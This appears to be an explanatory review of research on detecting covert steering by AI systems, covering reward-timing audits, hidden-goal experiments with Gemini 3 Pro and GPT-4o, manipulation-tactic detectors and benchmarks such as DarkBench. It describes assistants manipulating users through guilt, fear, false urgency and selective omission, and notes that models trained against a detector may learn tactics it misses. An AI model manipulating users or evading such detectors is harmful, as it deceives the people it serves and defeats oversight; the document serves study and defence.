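In a sound test, each person would play two sessions without a steerer. The experimenter would then randomly assign half of them to a steered third session and the rest to another unsteered one. The first session would provide the baseline, and the change would be measured from the second, so that one unlucky run of clicks could not affect both the baseline and the measured change. If low baselines predicted larger rises only in the steered group, a low baseline would be a real sign of susceptibility.

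### The proposed audit

George and colleagues turn their findings into a procedure for checking a system in use:

1. Fit a tiny network to each user's logged choices and outcomes.
2. Find each user's fixed point for unrewarded choices of one option.
3. Compare it with the range of fixed points that occurs naturally, without steering.
4. Treat drift outside this range as evidence that the system is using rewards to steer the user.

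They also propose using baseline fixed points to pick out vulnerable people in advance, which depends on the doubtful correlation.

They call the procedure deployable, but neither abstract gives a false-alarm rate or the share of steered people it would catch. These rates can't be calculated from the shift from −0.24 to +1.11 alone, because they also depend on how widely individuals vary around the two values. Suppose fixed points follow a bell curve in both groups, and the auditor sets the limit to flag 5% of unsteered people. The audit would then catch about 85% of steered people if the standard deviation were 0.5 logits, but only about 38% if it were 1 logit. A permutation test on hundreds of people could give p < 0.001 in either case.

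The third step assumes that the auditor has records from comparable people whom nobody was steering. The bandit game has such a group. But in a product that has always timed its rewards to keep people using it, the "natural" range would already include steered behavior, and the audit would flag only users who differed from the rest.

In the second abstract, George and colleagues suggest that their method could warn of steering before any effect on behaviour is observable. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the network's only input is behaviour. But the method could detect a change in how someone reacts to disappointment before the change shows up in a cruder measure, such as the share of clicks on the target. George and colleagues could test this by fitting the network to only the first 20, 40 or 60 rounds of each steered session and comparing how early each measure separates the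 groups.

### Comparing assigned with collected rewards

The system's own records are a more direct place to look for steering done through the timing of rewards. The bandit steerer makes sure that the rewards a player misses are mostly on the unwanted square, so comparing the rewards it assigned with those the player collected should expose the steering.

As an illustration with invented results, suppose that a player clicks the target in 70 of 100 rounds, and that each square has 25 rewards. If the timing of the rewards has nothing to do with her choices, she should collect about 70% of the target's rewards and 30% of the other square's:

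| | Assigned | Expected if timing ignores her | Found in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 25 | 17.5 | 24 |
| Other square | 25 | 7.5 | 2 |

Collecting 24 of the target square's rewards and 2 of the other square's would suggest that the rewards were timed to her clicks. If we keep her clicks fixed and shuffle the target's rewards over the 100 rounds, she would collect 24 or more in about one shuffle in 2,000. If we shuffle the other square's rewards the same way, she would collect 2 or fewer in about one shuffle in 270. Her total of 26 would not reveal the timing, because it is close to the 25 she would have expected.

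Her choice record alone also could not show whether she was steered. It shows 24 rewards from 70 clicks on the target, a rate of 34%, and 2 from 30 clicks on the other square, a rate of 7%. A game without steering, in which the target really rewarded clicks about five times as often, would produce the same kind of record, and preferring the target would then be sensible. The two situations differ only in the rewards she did not collect, which never appear on her screen and which no network, however well fitted, can recover from her clicks.

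The check therefore needs a log of every reward the system assigned in each round, including those on options the person did not choose. The original experiment could have produced such a log, because the game fetched its reward information from a separate program before each choice (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*). If a system works out the reward only after the person chooses, it has no reward to log for the other option. An auditor would then need access to the program itself to find out what reward it would have assigned if the person had chosen differently.

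A lopsided result can occur without steering. A player who works out a pattern in the rewards can collect more than her share, but she would normally do so on both squares, whereas a steerer raises her share on one and lowers it on the other. Schedules that bunch the rewards together are harder to rule out. If the target's rewards all fall in one stretch of the session, the player may notice that the target is giving rewards and click it in 90% of those rounds. She would then collect about 22 of its 25 rewards, even though the schedule doesn't depend on her choices.

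Comparing players can reveal a steerer that reacts to their choices. A fixed schedule assigns everyone the same rewards in round 40, while a reactive steerer allocates rewards differently depending on whether a player has just strayed from the target. With enough players, this difference will show in the log. But a fixed schedule can also steer people, as the static entries in the Choice Engineering Competition did. To find out whether one does, an investigator has to test it on new players alongside shuffled versions of the same rewards.

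## What do controlled experiments with AI advisers and chat systems show?

To test a chat assistant for covert steering, researchers can give it a hidden goal, randomly assign some participants to talk to it, and compare their choices with those of the other participants. Werner and colleagues did this with two novels, and other experiments have covered money, health and politics. Some experiments separately measure how often a system uses manipulative tactics (propensity) and how much it changes people's beliefs or behaviour (efficacy).

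### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments. Each experiment covered one combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (the UK, the US or India).

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a proposal under debate in their country. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and in health, they chose between two food supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects.

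The researchers then randomly split them into three groups of roughly equal size. One group read six cards, all arguing for the same side. In finance, for example, three cards praised one fund and three criticised the other. The other two groups chatted with Gemini for at least five turns, while it followed hidden instructions to argue for one side. Under "explicit steering", the researchers also instructed Gemini to use particular manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", they listed no tactics and instructed it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

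Afterwards, participants gave their view again. Akbulut and colleagues counted a view as strengthened if the person started on the promoted side or at the midpoint, and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the promoted end of the scale. Someone who began at 60 had to reach 80. They counted a view as flipped if the person started on the opposite side and crossed the midpoint, so a move from 49 to 51 was enough.

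Participants also faced two tests of behaviour. The first asked for a commitment that cost nothing, such as signing a petition or agreeing to talk to a financial or health adviser. The second asked them to give up or risk money. In the policy experiments, they could donate some of their bonus ($3 in the US) to a non-profit that shared their final view. In finance, they could stake an extra dollar or pound on their final allocation, with a chance of doubling it or losing half. In health, they could exchange part of their bonus for a few days' supply of the supplement they preferred. The non-profits, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants were meant to think that real money was at stake. This second test is more demanding than the hypothetical purchase in the bookshop experiment.

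The table shows the share of people with each outcome. The numbers in brackets are odds ratios relative to the cards.

| | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | | | |
| Strengthened view | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Flipped view | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Signed petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
| Donated bonus | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
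| **Finance** | | | |
| Strengthened view | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Flipped view | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Staked bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| **Health** | | | |
| Strengthened view | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Flipped view | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
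| Gave up bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In finance, explicit steering strengthened the views of 316 people and did not strengthen those of 328, for odds of 0.96. The cards strengthened the views of 99 people and not those of 489, for odds of 0.20. The ratio of these odds is 4.76, but strengthening was only about three times as likely with explicit steering (49%) as with the cards (17%).

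An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. In policy and finance, the 95% confidence intervals exclude 1 for every outcome except donations and requests for a financial adviser. In health, they exclude 1 only for the odds ratios of 0.73 and 1.42.

Behaviour changed less than belief, and in the policy experiments most of the change in behaviour seems to follow from the change in belief. Participants saw only a petition that matched their final view, so a chatbot that persuades more people will also collect more signatures. Gemini hardly made the people on its side more willing to act. If nobody who started on the promoted side left it, about 49% of the people who ended on that side signed after reading the cards, compared with 50% after non-explicit steering and 52% after explicit steering.

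The money test in finance, as Akbulut and colleagues define it, measures whether people stake their bonus on their own final allocation, so a person who rejected the advice and bet on the other fund also seems to count. The rise from 52% to about 60% may therefore show that chatting made people more confident in their plans, whichever fund they preferred.

### What the cards can and cannot isolate

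The chat groups differed from the card group in more than one way. Gemini had a hidden goal, but it also answered questions, responded to objections and could fit its arguments to the person. It probably gave people more information than six short cards could. The comparison measures the combined effect of these differences, so it cannot show how much of the effect comes from steering.

The cards were also one-sided, so the card readers were not a control group free of influence. People who read nothing might have changed their minds less often than the card readers, in which case the odds ratios understate the effect of a steering chatbot compared with being left alone. But the experiments also had no group that used an honest chatbot, which might have changed many people's minds too. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues did include a neutral chatbot, which makes it better at separating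 the effect of steering from the effect of conversation.

How well the cards worked also affects the comparison between topics. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that manipulation was most effective in finance, but explicit steering strengthened a smaller share of views in finance (49%) than in policy (56%) or health (59%). Finance has the largest odds ratio because the cards there strengthened only 17% of views. The results for flipped views support the conclusion better, since the two finance chat groups had both the highest rates and the highest odds ratios in the table.

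In health, by contrast, non-explicit steering strengthened fewer views than the cards did, 50% compared with 58% (odds ratio 0.73, confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). Half of these people still moved a long way towards the supplement that Gemini was promoting, so the result doesn't show that the steering put them off. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they took the form of reviews by people who had tried the supplements, while the finance cards gave analysts' views.

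The chatbot was also worse at discussing health than policy. On a scale from 1 to 5, people in the non-explicit group rated its helpfulness at 2.71 in health and 4.25 in policy, and found it more repetitive in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. If so, a different model, or the same one with different safeguards, could produce different results.

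These experiments also provide little evidence about whether the steering was covert. The goal was hidden, and in finance and health the researchers told participants that they were testing a new AI platform, which gave them little reason to suspect steering. But the researchers asked whether the chatbot was helpful and balanced, not whether it was promoting a particular side. In policy, participants rated it on average 3.70 out of 5 for being balanced and objective under non-explicit steering, and 3.50 under explicit steering. These ratings suggest that many people did not see it as an advocate, but asking them to name the side it favoured would have been a much more sensitive test.

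### Differences between countries

For all 12 combinations of subject and outcome, the results differed significantly between at least two of the three countries. India differed from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the appendix shows the UK and the US differing from each other in only 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to make both kinds of commitment, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views on policy and to donate.

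Akbulut and colleagues take this as evidence that results on manipulation from one region may not hold in another. That is plausible, but these tests don't establish it, because they pool all three groups in each country, including the people who only read cards. Suppose 20% of card readers and 25% of chat users donated in one country, and 40% and 45% in another. Donation rates would differ greatly between the two countries, but the chatbot would add 5 percentage points in both. To show that steering works differently by country, the researchers would have to compare the gap between chat users and card readers across countries.

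### Counting tactics and measuring effects

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check every reply that Gemini gave in the policy experiments for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- turning people against an out-group
- casting doubt on other sources of information
- casting doubt on the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
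- false urgency or scarcity

At least one of these appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Fear, guilt and hostility to an out-group were the most common.

The rate per reply understates how many people encountered a manipulative tactic, because everyone received several replies. If each of five replies independently had an 8.8% chance of containing a tactic, about 37% of conversations would contain at least one. At 30.3% per reply, about 84% would. The true shares are likely to be lower because tactics probably cluster in some conversations, but the non-explicit group still encountered some manipulation.

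Explicit steering produced more than three times as many replies with tactics as non-explicit steering, but changed people little more. In policy, it strengthened 56% of views, compared with 55% for non-explicit steering, and flipped 49%, compared with 46%. None of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two chat groups. Because the researchers assigned people to these groups at random, this is the best evidence in the study that a higher propensity does not have to mean a higher efficacy. The comparison is weakened by two differences in the instructions, since one set asked for tactics and the other prohibited deception.

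In finance, however, explicit steering strengthened significantly more views than non-explicit steering, and in health it flipped more views. The extra tactics may explain these differences, but Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the counting model's accuracy.

People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. No tactic was significantly linked to what people did afterwards.

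Nobody randomly assigned the tactics, so we can't conclude that fear and guilt backfire. Gemini may have used appeals to fear when a person was already resisting, which would make the link negative even if the appeals helped a little. To find out what a tactic does, researchers would have to assign it at random while keeping the goal and the rest of the instructions the same.

Propensity and efficacy also correspond to different harms. Akbulut and colleagues hold that an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if it fails, so the frequency of attempts matters in itself. Efficacy covers the consequences, but it counts every change of mind, including those caused by good arguments. High efficacy alone is therefore not evidence of manipulation, and a system that rarely uses manipulative tactics may still have a lot of influence.

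### A neutral assistant as the comparison

A smaller experiment includes a neutral chatbot, which the DeepMind study lacks. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants, all based on GPT-4o. Each person worked through three imaginary situations, either financial (such as buying a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as a conflict with a close friend).

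Each situation came with four options, one clearly best for the imaginary person and three harmful. In the financial situations, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that cost more than the budget allowed, and one with a low initial price but continuing fees. In the emotional situations, the harmful options were to avoid the problem, to vent without trying to solve it, and to blame oneself. Participants rated all four options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

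The neutral assistant had instructions to help the participant. The second assistant had a hidden goal and scored 100 points for steering the participant to one harmful option, 50 for either of the others and none for the best one. The third had the same goal and scoring, plus a list of tactics from research on manipulation, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency. All three had access to the participant's personality traits.

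Sabour and colleagues counted a shift as harmful when someone's top-rated option changed from the best one to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another. A beneficial shift was usually a change from a harmful option to the best one.

| | Harmful shifts, financial | Beneficial shifts, financial | Harmful shifts, emotional | Beneficial shifts, emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
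| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper reports two versions of the financial results. In its abstract, the rate of harmful shifts is 62.3% with the hidden goal, 59.6% with added tactics and 35.8% with the neutral assistant. The table uses figures from the detailed results, which are probably correct because they add up to 100% with the paper's other categories. The effect is large in both versions, at about 33 points in the detailed results and about 26 in the abstract.

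The discrepancy matters for one of the paper's conclusions, that people are easier to manipulate in financial decisions than in emotional ones. Sabour and colleagues argue this because harmful shifts were more common in financial decisions (49.4% across all three assistants, against 32.2% for emotional decisions). But harmful shifts were also more common there with the neutral assistant, which had no hidden goal. A hidden goal raised the rate by about 30 percentage points in emotional decisions. In financial decisions, it raised the rate by 33 points according to the detailed figures, or 26 according to the abstract. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that either kind of decision is more vulnerable.

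All three groups had a conversation, so the differences between them come from the assistants' instructions, which is a clear advantage over the comparison with cards. But the neutral assistant gave good advice that moved many people to the best option, so the gap between the groups combines the harm done by the hidden goal with the loss of that help. A group with no assistant would show how much each contributes.

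The situations were hypothetical, and participants were judging what would suit someone else's budget or friendship. People may follow an assistant more readily when a bad choice won't affect them, or when the needs are not their own.

### Why a list of tactics added so little

The assistant with a list of tactics caused almost exactly as many harmful shifts as the one without. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to influence people, even without sophisticated tactics.

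Even the assistant without the list was instructed to reason about the user's beliefs, desires and emotions, and to consider weaknesses that might go with their personality, before choosing a strategy. GPT-4o had presumably also learned from its training data how people flatter and pressure one another, so a list of tactics may have added little. The experiment shows that giving such a list to an assistant that already has a manipulative goal makes little difference. It doesn't show that the tactics themselves make no difference, because no version of the assistant had the goal but avoided tactics altogether.

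When the assistant had the list of tactics, it mostly used the pleasant ones. It associated the harmful option with good feelings in 30% of its replies in financial situations and 46% in emotional ones, and used charm in another 14% and 15%. It rarely used guilt or tried to make people doubt their own judgement. A warm and encouraging assistant may seem much the same whether or not it has such a list.

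The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Each assistant dealt with about 114 financial decisions, so the difference of −1.8 points has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±13 points. The real margin is probably wider, because each person made three of the decisions. Added tactics could have raised harmful shifts by around 10 points without the experiment detecting it.

The tactics may have made the steering easier to notice. When asked an open question about their overall impression, 28.9% of people in the financial situations mentioned signs of influence if the assistant had the list of tactics, compared with 13.2% if it had only the goal and none if it was neutral. The difference between the two manipulative assistants was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). In the emotional situations, fewer than 10% mentioned influence with any of the assistants. Nobody asked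 participants directly about influence, so more of them may have had suspicions they did not write down.

Together with the policy results from Gemini, this makes it fairly likely that telling a capable model to use manipulative tactics adds little to its influence once it has a side to argue for. An investigator who finds no such tactics in a system's instructions can therefore take little reassurance from that.

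### Advisers that use a model of the person

Neither Gemini nor GPT-4o had a learner model in these experiments, as the bandit steerer did. Two other experiments gave one to an adviser.

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, NeurIPS 2024) studies the explanations that often accompany an AI system's recommendations. Participants did tasks such as judging whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. For each case, an AI system gave a recommendation and showed how much each fact about the person, such as age or occupation, had supposedly counted towards it.

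Li and Yin recorded how 272 people used such advice across four tasks, and trained a network to predict their decisions. The network was right 65 to 79% of the time, depending on the task. They then used it to alter the explanations, but not the recommendations, to make new participants more likely to reach a decision the researchers had chosen. In the income task, for example, they tried to get people to judge men as high earners and women as low earners.

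People who saw the altered explanations made significantly less fair decisions than people who saw explanations produced by standard methods. Li and Yin measured fairness by comparing how often participants made a given kind of mistake about each group. When the researchers used the same method to guide people towards accurate decisions, accuracy improved in most of the tasks.

Li and Yin randomly assigned people to the different explanations and gave every group the same recommendations, which isolated the effect of the explanations much better than the card experiments isolated steering. They also report that people generally failed to notice anything wrong. But participants had rated the explanations on qualities such as usefulness and transparency, and a person can find an explanation useful while suspecting something is odd about it. Asking participants to choose between genuine and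 altered explanations would test awareness more directly.

In the second experiment, *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), three people and an AI assistant answered trivia questions as a team, and the people did not know that the assistant was working against them. The assistant influenced the group's decisions using a model of how their trust in it changed over time. The researchers tested two such models, one based on ideas from psychology and the other learned from data, and the assistant harmed the team effectively with both.

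The model learned from data best predicted how people would rate their teammates, but the model based on psychology did almost as well. Similarly, in the reward games, the hand-written rules of RaCaS did about as well as a trained algorithm.

### How developers use these tests

AI companies can run such experiments before they release a model. Google DeepMind published its first results on manipulation with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The study by Akbulut and colleagues covers the same results and adds counts of tactics and detailed results by subject and country. The company has released the materials so that others can repeat the experiments.

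King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, reports that Google DeepMind has added an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. The level is meant to identify models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour through direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. King gives no numerical threshold for the level, such as an odds ratio.

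Experiments with such small stakes could hardly supply one on their own, and King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour in the real world. It is more realistic to run the same experiment on successive models, with the same cards, instructions and kind of participants, and look for a large rise in efficacy.

Explicit steering is the relevant condition for a misuse threshold, because a person who wants to manipulate others will instruct the model to do so. A model might also manipulate people without being told to, but non-explicit steering does not test this, since Gemini still had a hidden goal.

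The closest evidence comes from conversations in which Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play the participant. When Gemini was told only to help this simulated person reach a decision, 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 22.3% under non-explicit steering and 64.5% under explicit steering. The two steering rates are more than double those with real people, so simulated conversations are a poor guide to absolute rates. But they suggest that a model with a hidden goal uses manipulative tactics far more often, even when it isn't told to use them.

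## Can manipulation be detected from the text of a conversation?

Akbulut and colleagues used a second language model to count appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and other tactics in Gemini's replies. Anyone with the text of a conversation can run a detector like this without needing a comparison group or questioning the participant. However, it can only find steering that shows in the wording.

### How a transcript detector works

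Researchers start with a list of manipulation tactics and a definition of each. People read sample conversations and label the tactics they find. The researchers then either train a classifier to label new text the same way or use a general-purpose language model as a judge. They give the judge the definitions and a conversation, and it returns a yes-or-no answer or a score. They compare its output with the human labels to decide how far to trust it.

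Two readers who usually answer "no" will often agree by luck, so researchers correct for chance with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If readers agree on 80% of conversations and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, their kappa is 0.6.

In an invented example, a customer asks a shop's assistant whether to insure her new phone for £8 a month. The assistant replies, "This offer ends in ten minutes, and you'd never forgive yourself if you dropped it." A tactic detector would probably flag false urgency and an appeal to fear. It could be wrong about the urgency, because the transcript doesn't show whether the offer really ends in ten minutes.

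Suppose instead that the assistant says only that a new screen costs £120, that the policy covers accidental damage and that signing up takes two minutes. Every sentence is true, and none matches a tactic on the list. But the assistant has left out that the customer must pay the first £100 of any repair. Two years of cover would cost her £192 and save her £20 on a broken screen.

A judge would need the policy document as well as the transcript to catch this selective emphasis. Even with both, it couldn't tell whether the assistant was steering her or had never been told about the £100. Many conversations would give better evidence. If the assistant regularly mentions such charges on rival policies but never on the shop's own, ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

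### Learning from film scripts

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides a widely used set of labels for 4,000 dialogues from film scripts. Three people read each dialogue and decided whether it contained manipulation. If it did, they chose from 11 techniques, such as feigning innocence or intimidation, and five vulnerabilities, such as naivety or low self-esteem. Their agreement on whether a dialogue contained manipulation was only moderate (kappa = 0.596).

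Wang and colleagues then tested language models on the 2,915 dialogues where all three readers had agreed, which makes the test easier. Manipulative dialogues outnumbered the others by more than two to one, so always answering "manipulative" would have been right about 69% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo was right 65.7% of the time with no examples in its prompt and 72.4% with three. Llama-2-13B, a smaller model, reached 76.8% after training on the dataset.

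False alarms were common. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 of 899 clean dialogues (35%), and Llama-2-13B flagged 879 before training. If manipulation is much rarer in ordinary conversations than in this dataset, most flags at these rates would be wrong. Wang and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4 tended to mistake swearing and other rudeness for manipulation. Rudeness is a poor cue for checking chat assistants, since the manipulative assistants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment relied mostly on charm and pleasant associations.

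These models are from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do. The test dialogues are a more lasting problem. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) objects that films follow familiar tropes, and uses dialogues from reality shows instead. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) takes 5,000 dialogues from web videos, where people hesitate and interrupt one another as they do in daily life. But these are still conversations between people, and an assistant with something to sell may manipulate differently.

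### Provoking a model with test prompts

A transcript judge can also measure a model's propensity to manipulate. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, wrote 660 prompts to provoke "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that lead users to act against their own intentions. The benchmark has six categories:

- favouring the developer's own products
- fostering a friendship that keeps the user coming back (user retention)
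- sycophancy
- posing as a person or as having human feelings
- producing harmful content
- changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it (sneaking)

Fourteen models answered every prompt once, and three language models judged the answers. On average, 48% of answers showed the dark pattern that the prompt was meant to provoke. The rate ranged from 30% for the best model to 61% for the worst. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%.

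These rates come from prompts meant to provoke the behaviour, so they don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. Some categories also have little to do with steering the user. A model that writes an essay in favour of starvation diets on request is doing something dangerous, but it isn't manipulating the person who asked. In the user retention category, the prompts come from people looking for friendship or emotional support, and a judge may count a kind reply to a lonely person as a dark pattern.

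The judges agreed fairly well with human labels on 1,680 examples, with an overall kappa between 0.70 and 0.75. For sycophancy, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people on 89% of examples but had a kappa of only 0.27, because sycophancy was so rare that the two would have agreed on about 85% by chance. A judge can therefore look accurate while being poor at recognising the tactic. Gemini was also more lenient than the other judges when Gemini models favoured their own brand.

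DarkBench tested models that are now old. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, presented in 2026 at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) tested nearly 40 models released up to mid-2025. It used 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English and found dark patterns in 28.2% of answers in Chinese and 28.9% in English. The drop from DarkBench's 48% is not evidence that models improved, because the prompts, categories and judges were different and *DarkBench+* left out refusals. User retention remained very common, at 72.4% in Chinese and 75.2% in English, compared with 77% in DarkBench.

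*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models in four-turn conversations instead of single prompts. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each received a hidden instruction about their main objective and advised a user played by GPT-4o in 1,000 scenarios. GPT-4o also judged the conversations, scoring 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower although it is about as capable, so capable models are not necessarily manipulative.

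The judge in CogManip read the models' private reasoning as well as their replies. This could expose selective emphasis, for instance if the phone shop's assistant reasoned that it should avoid mentioning the £100. Users and outside investigators normally see only the reply.

### Do flagged conversations change people more?

None of these tests measures whether the flagged text affected a real person. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) measures this with PUPPET, a dataset built from 1,035 people's conversations with GPT-4o.

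Each participant picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. Participants rated the statement again after five to ten exchanges with GPT-4o.

The researchers randomly assigned people to six versions of the assistant. Two were neutral, and the other four had a hidden incentive, either harmful to the user or meant to benefit them, and chose from a changing list of tactics. Three of the six also used the participant's profile.

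Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o examine every conversation using prompts from earlier detectors, including MentalManip and tools for finding manipulation in courtrooms (CLAIM), lying (AI-LieDar) and unethical persuasion (PersuSafety). Separately, they asked four language models to predict each person's second rating. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, which is how much of the variation between people in one measure goes along with variation in the other.

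| | Compared with | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MentalManip | Size of change | −0.022 | less than 0.1% |
| CLAIM | Size of change | 0.039 | about 0.2% |
| AI-LieDar | Size of change | 0.007 | less than 0.1% |
| PersuSafety, any unethical strategy | Size of change | −0.023 | about 0.1% |
| PersuSafety, persuasiveness from 1 to 5 | Size of change | 0.137 | about 2% |
| Predictions by language models | Change with its direction | 0.362 to 0.436 | 13% to 19% |

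The best of the earlier tools, with a correlation of 0.137, rates how persuasive the conversation is overall and does not look for tactics. None of the tools that looked for manipulation or lying had a correlation distinguishable from zero.

The language models in the last row had two advantages, in that they had to predict the direction of the change as well as its size, which is a different task, and they knew the person's first rating. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but can fall by 95, and extreme first ratings also tend to regress to the mean. A simple formula based on the first rating might therefore predict part of the change without using the conversation. Shen and colleagues report no such baseline, so the 13% to 19% can't all be credited to reading the transcript.

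The predictions were also imprecise. Guessing the average change for every participant would give a typical error of about 22.4 points (the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight). The error was 20.0 points for GPT-4o and 21.9 for Llama-3.1-70B. Adding participants' personality scores and other personal details made little difference.

### What the size of a change measures

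Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, up or down. Some of this movement would have happened without any conversation, because people don't place a slider in the same spot twice. For example, if each rating contained a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the two ratings would differ by about 11 points on average even if nobody changed their mind. No group gave two ratings without a conversation in between, so the size of this fluctuation is unknown. The neutral groups can't be used to measure it, because an even-handed conversation can also change people's minds.

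The figure also treats a 20-point move towards the assistant's goal the same as a 20-point move away from it. The average change across all six groups, with rises and falls cancelling out, was only about 3.3 points. This average doesn't measure the steering either, because harmful and beneficial incentives pushed in different directions.

Comparing the groups is more informative. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the assistant had a harmful incentive as when it was neutral, so the assistants did steer people. A fairer test of the detectors would measure whether they can tell the steered conversations from the neutral ones.

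A small check by Shen and colleagues suggests that careful readers can detect manipulation from the text of a conversation. Two people rated 17 conversations from 1 to 5 for how strongly the assistant pursued a hidden incentive. The average was 4.54 for assistants with an incentive and 1.42 for neutral ones. A language model that followed the same instructions gave averages of 2.17 and 1.17, a much smaller gap. The two people agreed well about the pursuit of an incentive (0.80 on a scale similar to kappa) but much less about which tactic a reply contained (0.47), so it may be easier to recognize that an assistant is pursuing an incentive than to identify its tactics. But readers have to know which incentive to look for, and someone investigating a product often won't.

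The weak results for tactics are still some evidence, even though the measure is flawed. Random fluctuation makes any correlation smaller, yet the persuasiveness rating was still related to the same measure. With 1,035 people, a true correlation much above 0.1 is unlikely for any of the yes-or-no detectors. This fits Akbulut and colleagues' finding that explicit steering more than tripled the rate of tactics but changed few additional minds about policy. Counting tactics is probably a poor way to estimate how much a conversation influenced someone.

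Yue and colleagues seem to find the opposite. In their simulated conversations, a model's manipulation score had a correlation of −0.89 with the user's resistance, so users resisted more manipulative assistants less. But GPT-4o played the user and also scored both the manipulation and the resistance. A judge that rates a conversation as highly manipulative may also be more likely to rate the user as giving in. The correlation is also based on 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, and averaging removes most of the variation between conversations. The result is therefore weak evidence about real people.

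### What each kind of detector is good for

Shen and colleagues themselves defend tactic detectors, arguing that finding deceptive or manipulative language is valuable even if it doesn't predict belief change. Akbulut and colleagues hold that an attempt at manipulation wrongs the person even when it fails. If so, a companion app that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye is objectionable whether or not they stay.

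Developers can also use tactic detectors before a model reaches users. They can run the same test prompts on each new version, score the replies with the same judge, and check whether more are flagged. Such a test might have caught the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update before release.

This advantage weakens if the developer also uses the detector to train the model. The model may then score low only because it has learned tactics the detector doesn't recognise, as the booking chatbot did when Williams and colleagues filtered its training data.

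Models that predict belief change are better suited to sorting through large numbers of conversations. An investigator could use them to find the topics on which an assistant seems most influential, then run a randomised comparison on those topics. The models' errors are too large to support a conclusion about any one person, and the models can't separate steering from good advice. A model might correctly predict that the phone shop's reply would convince the customer, but it would make the same prediction if the policy had no £100 charge and the assistant had told her everything that mattered.

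## When can a test bed show that a detector works?

An investigator who flags a user of a real product as steered usually can't find out whether the flag was right. In a test bed, the experimenter randomly chooses whom to steer and knows the target action, so they can count a detector's mistakes and check whether it identifies the direction of steering correctly.

### Cases to flag and cases to leave alone

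The number of mistakes means little unless the test includes cases that could fool the detector. For a detector of reward timing in the bandit game, a full test would need four kinds of session:

1. A steerer times the rewards. The detector should flag these players (a positive control).
2. The same rewards arrive in shuffled order. The detector should not flag these players (a negative control).
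3. One square really does pay more often, whatever the player clicks. Players will come to prefer it, but the detector should not flag them.
4. A steerer uses a method that was absent from the detector's development data, such as the regular patterns of RaCaS. The detector should flag these players too.

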